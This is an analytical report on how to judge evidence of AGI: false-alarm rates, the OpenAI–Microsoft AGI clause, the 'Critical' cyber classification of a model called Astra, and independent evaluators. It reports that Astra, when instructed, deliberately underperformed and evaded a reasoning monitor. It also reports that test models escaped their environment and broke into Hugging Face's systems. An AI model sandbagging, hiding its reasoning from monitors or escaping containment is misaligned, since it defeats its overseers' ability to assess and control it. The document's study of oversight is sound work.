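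Etzioni's critic replies that the probability isn't tiny. Nobody calls it Pascal's wager when people wear seatbelts or insure their houses, even though the risks they're guarding against are much less likely on any given day than the arrival of human-level AI in the near future.

The reply works if the probability is something like 5%, but it doesn't justify the phrase "even a small likelihood," which sets no lower limit. Someone who uses the argument has to estimate the probability and the cost of the precaution, and accept that the precaution isn't worthwhile if its expected benefit is smaller than its cost. Omaar's comparison is useful because an argument that would also justify building defenses against aliens must be flawed. But the comparison has less force against AI, because companies are openly trying to build AGI and their systems improve every year.

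Omaar's examples are also about expensive measures, such as restricting spacecraft. Governments that rejected those measures still funded some of the search for alien life, so the comparison is a stronger argument against expensive precautions than against watching for general intelligence.

### Too many false alarms

In the worked example, 285 of the 330 alarms were false. If an institute announced possible AGI 20 times and was wrong 17 times, about the same rate, many people would stop listening and might ignore a warning that mattered. Grace collected a month's worth of posts from people who were ignoring fire alarms in airports, hospitals and their own homes. One wrote that the alarm in their building went off so casually that they would ignore it in a real fire.

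Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they think it is better to spend slightly too much on signs that turn out to mean nothing than to miss an important one. They mention that a wrong map could waste resources and distract people from more important issues, but they don't count the loss of trust, which would make every later warning less effective.

Evaluators could reduce false alarms by confirming a result before announcing it, as SETI researchers do. Suppose the evaluators in the example also required a pass on a second test, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors. False alarms would fall from 285 to about 86, and a system that passed both tests would have a 32% chance of being AGI. However, the evaluators would miss about 10 of the 50 true cases instead of 5. If the two tests shared a flaw, the second would help much less.

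An institute could also publish probabilities. If it gives a system a 14% chance of meeting its definition of AGI and the system falls short, the estimate is not a false alarm, just as a forecast of a 14% chance of rain is not wrong on a dry day. The institute would be judged on whether about 14% of the systems given that estimate turned out to be AGI. People may still hear "AGI is here," so a single weak result should prompt only a small response, such as more testing.

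### Giving developers a target

A published sign of AGI is also a goal for people who want to build it. At Yudkowsky's conference, the panelists knew that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room. If they had named something that wasn't hard enough, Yudkowsky writes, Hassabis would have told DeepMind to do it. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that their method might speed up AI by bringing experts together to work out which problems matter most. They want people to use it with caution, but think the chance to debate the effects of AI in advance outweighs that risk.

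They may be right, since AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their models and plenty of researchers to identify the bottlenecks. A test probably affects what developers work on next more than how fast the field moves. But an organization that exists only to give warnings can avoid some of the risk, because it doesn't have to offer prizes for high scores, as ARC Prize does, or publish a detailed account of what AI systems still lack.

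The damage to the test itself is more certain. If developers practice on similar tasks and the false alarm rate rises from 30% to 50%, a pass in the worked example no longer reaches the 10% threshold. Evaluators therefore need to replace their tests regularly, and any claim that watching takes few resources should account for that work.

### Should evaluators watch for specific dangers instead?

AGI has so many definitions that two evaluators could see the same results and disagree about whether it had arrived. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that the more abstract and ambiguous an event is, the less reliable the map of its warning signs will be. A critic could conclude that evaluators should test for particular dangerous abilities instead of AGI, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies already have thresholds for some of these abilities.

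This is the strongest objection. A system can be dangerous long before it is general. Astra, for example, got a perfect score on the ExploitBench cybersecurity test but fell short on Epoch AI's office work. Anyone who waited for AGI before worrying about cyberattacks would have started too late. People can also act more easily on the result of a specific test. If a model can break into networks, they know to improve network security, but learning that a model may be AGI doesn't point them to any particular response.

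A list of dangerous abilities is limited to dangers someone has thought of. Begoli and Sadovnik warn that AI may develop abilities that existing tests don't measure. A system that quickly learns almost anything could acquire a dangerous skill after its release, even if it lacked that skill when evaluators tested it. Tests of how fast a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and how long it can work without help, would give some warning of this.

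Evaluators can test for specific dangers without agreeing on a definition of AGI. They can treat general ability as a reason to test more thoroughly, for example by repeating those tests more often when a model learns new tasks much faster than its predecessor. Money for testing is limited, so tests for known dangers should come first, because a positive result is easier to interpret and act on.

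## Who should judge the evidence, and what should a result set in motion?

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and for years a clause in their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed a way to decide whether it had.

### A hundred billion dollars, then a panel

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement had a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than generality, but it is a poor sign of how general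 a system is. A company might earn that much from a narrow system with no competitors, and far less from a general system if rivals sold one too.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on AGI:

- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
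- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud in selling access to OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI was declared. Even so, *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* points out that OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI as soon as possible, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process down. A neutral panel was a sensible response to that conflict.

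The companies did not publish the panel's criteria, its members or how those members would be chosen. TechRadar noted that the announcement said only that a panel would verify the declaration, and Scientific American asked how the experts would decide. In February 2026 the companies said their contractual definition of AGI had not changed, so they did have one, but outsiders could not check a verdict against it.

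The panel then lost most of its purpose. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's license became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. He is probably right, but OpenAI did not mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to its research methods, so part of the clause may survive.

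When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right. The companies had tied them to fixed dates instead of the arrival of AGI, which they would have struggled to verify. There is no public sign that anyone has asked the panel for a verdict on GPT-6 Astra or any other model.

### Rules for one ability at a time

AI companies' safety frameworks avoid the problem of defining AGI by attaching safeguards to particular abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds called High and Critical for abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

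A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

These conditions are still open to interpretation. For example, they don't put a number on "many". But they describe something a tester can try to make a model do, and they make clear what the safeguards have to prevent.

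### How Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, moved testing into isolated environments and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

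On ExploitBench, Astra had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorized.

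Next, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Starting from an account with few privileges, it also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

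Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This counts somewhat against the classification, since both conditions require success against well-protected systems. OpenAI's own evidence came from one browser and one operating system, which is not obviously "many." A stricter reader could have chosen High, but the higher level was still reasonable because wrongly choosing High could have led to the release of a powerful hacking tool without enough protection.

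On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical classification, the company's first. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task partway through.

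Fried reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organizations and that paying customers would get it within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

The process was careful, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough while it had a product waiting for release.

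### What a list of dangers misses

A threshold for cyberattack ability can identify a dangerous model whether or not it is generally intelligent. Thresholds can also allow for ability that a test fails to show. In biology, OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, because a model that declines to help may still know how. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The threshold for concern was 80%, so Astra exceeded it only when refusals were counted.

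This correction works only when a model refuses openly. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to hide its abilities. The test isn't evidence that Astra makes that choice, because it was following instructions.

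Besides warning of skills that are not on the list, a measure of general ability would help assess how well a model can do AI research, which is on the list but differs from the other dangers. Research draws on many abilities at once, from fixing code to deciding which questions are worth asking. A model that speeds up AI research could also lead later models to cross all the other thresholds sooner.

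OpenAI placed Astra below High in this category, even though Astra scored 78% on a test made from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its "automated research intern." AI can evidently do a good deal of research work before the company's threshold requires a response.

Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no." More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

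METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A company can reach the right conclusion about a threshold for inadequate reasons, and outsiders may not find out unless someone independent reviews the evidence.

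For AI research, a measured change in the speed of progress would be a better trigger than full automation. A company could commit in advance to stronger security and outside review if, say, its models began improving twice as fast as they had the year before. The company would have to measure this continuously, because it can use a model for research months before releasing it.

### Who checks the developers?

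Outside testers used to examine models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check of the finished product could not have caught that. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to problems, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports the conclusion.

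Outside evaluators also learn less when they have little time. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how easily people could monitor Astra but did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It said the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six evaluators from METR access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both get less access than METR and have more limited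 rights to publish.

In November OpenAI described its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular area of work, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A third set of checks comes from the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

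| Who checks | Access | Right to publish | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much like an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | METR depends on the company for access |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | OpenAI helps decide what they examine |
| White House auditors | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | The companies choose and hire them |

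The auditors could become the most important of the three, because they would cover companies that have let in few outsiders so far. But the companies made the commitment voluntarily, and minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

### Independent of whom?

Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But companies do give METR access and free tokens to use their models, and it couldn't do much of this work without them.

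In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same research center as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

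METR publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence on Opus 4.6 was inadequate, which partly answers the concern that METR is captive to the companies it evaluates. The concern that it lacks authority is stronger. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of examiners who work inside banks, but a government agency backs those examiners, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

A published assessment can leave out important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could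 not discuss.

That is much better than a silent deletion. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. A second evaluator with the same access could help by interpreting the evidence independently. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare the two companies, but a mistake in its method could affect both assessments.

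Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests all matter. A repeatable test is especially useful when the evidence is secret, because if two teams run it separately and get the same result, readers don't have to rely entirely on either team's interpretation.

### From a score to a response

No company has a public framework for responding when a model scores well on a test of *general* ability. The four checks in the table below all have precedents, but their order, the responses to them and their application to general ability are inferences from those precedents and from the ways tests go wrong.

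| Step | Precedent | Inferred response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclose the harness and the budget | ARC Prize published Astra's scores and costs with two harnesses | Treat the score as provisional, and repeat tests for known dangers |
| 2. Have someone else repeat the test on held-out items | Burnell and colleagues want secret tasks and independent checks | Tighten security inside the company and give outside evaluators more access |
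| 3. Seek a different kind of evidence | OpenAI followed its cybersecurity benchmarks with trials on real software | Delay a wide release while evaluators look for unlisted dangers |
| 4. Widen the safeguards | OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities and monitored its use | Limit the model's access to tools and sensitive systems, and monitor it across all kinds of work |

The second step can expose contamination or a lucky run, and the third can expose a test that measures the wrong ability. OpenAI's second set of browser flaws was a good example of the second step, except that OpenAI ran the test itself. An institute like the one Castro proposed could run such tests for general ability.

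In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 of them AGI, a model that passed the first test had a 14% chance of being AGI, because 285 of the 330 passes were false alarms. Suppose the evaluators follow the scheme, and half of the false alarms came from leaked items or luck. Repeating the test on fresh items removes those and raises the chance to 24%. The evaluators then give the remaining models several weeks of varied office work. If this trial has the same error rates as the first test but errs for unrelated reasons, a model that passes has about a 49% chance of being AGI.

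If safeguards would avert an average loss of $100 million from an AGI, they are worth up to $14 million after the first pass, $24 million after the repeat and $49 million after the work trial. The real figures are unknown, but the responses should likewise grow as the evidence strengthens. A company should encrypt the model and limit who can copy it without waiting for certainty, but it shouldn't withdraw a popular product because of one puzzle score.

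OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, almost four weeks before it settled the classification. This supports taking the easy precautions early. If a model shows a specific danger at any step, its developer should apply the safeguards for that danger at once, even if the model's abilities are narrow.

The response must also be reversible. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, but it says further laboratory studies may change this. A company that has widened its safeguards because of a test of general ability should relax them if the repeat test doesn't confirm the result or the model does badly in the work trial. It should publish these conditions before the results come in, and an outside evaluator should confirm they have been met. Otherwise a company eager to sell its model could find reasons to dismiss the evidence afterward.
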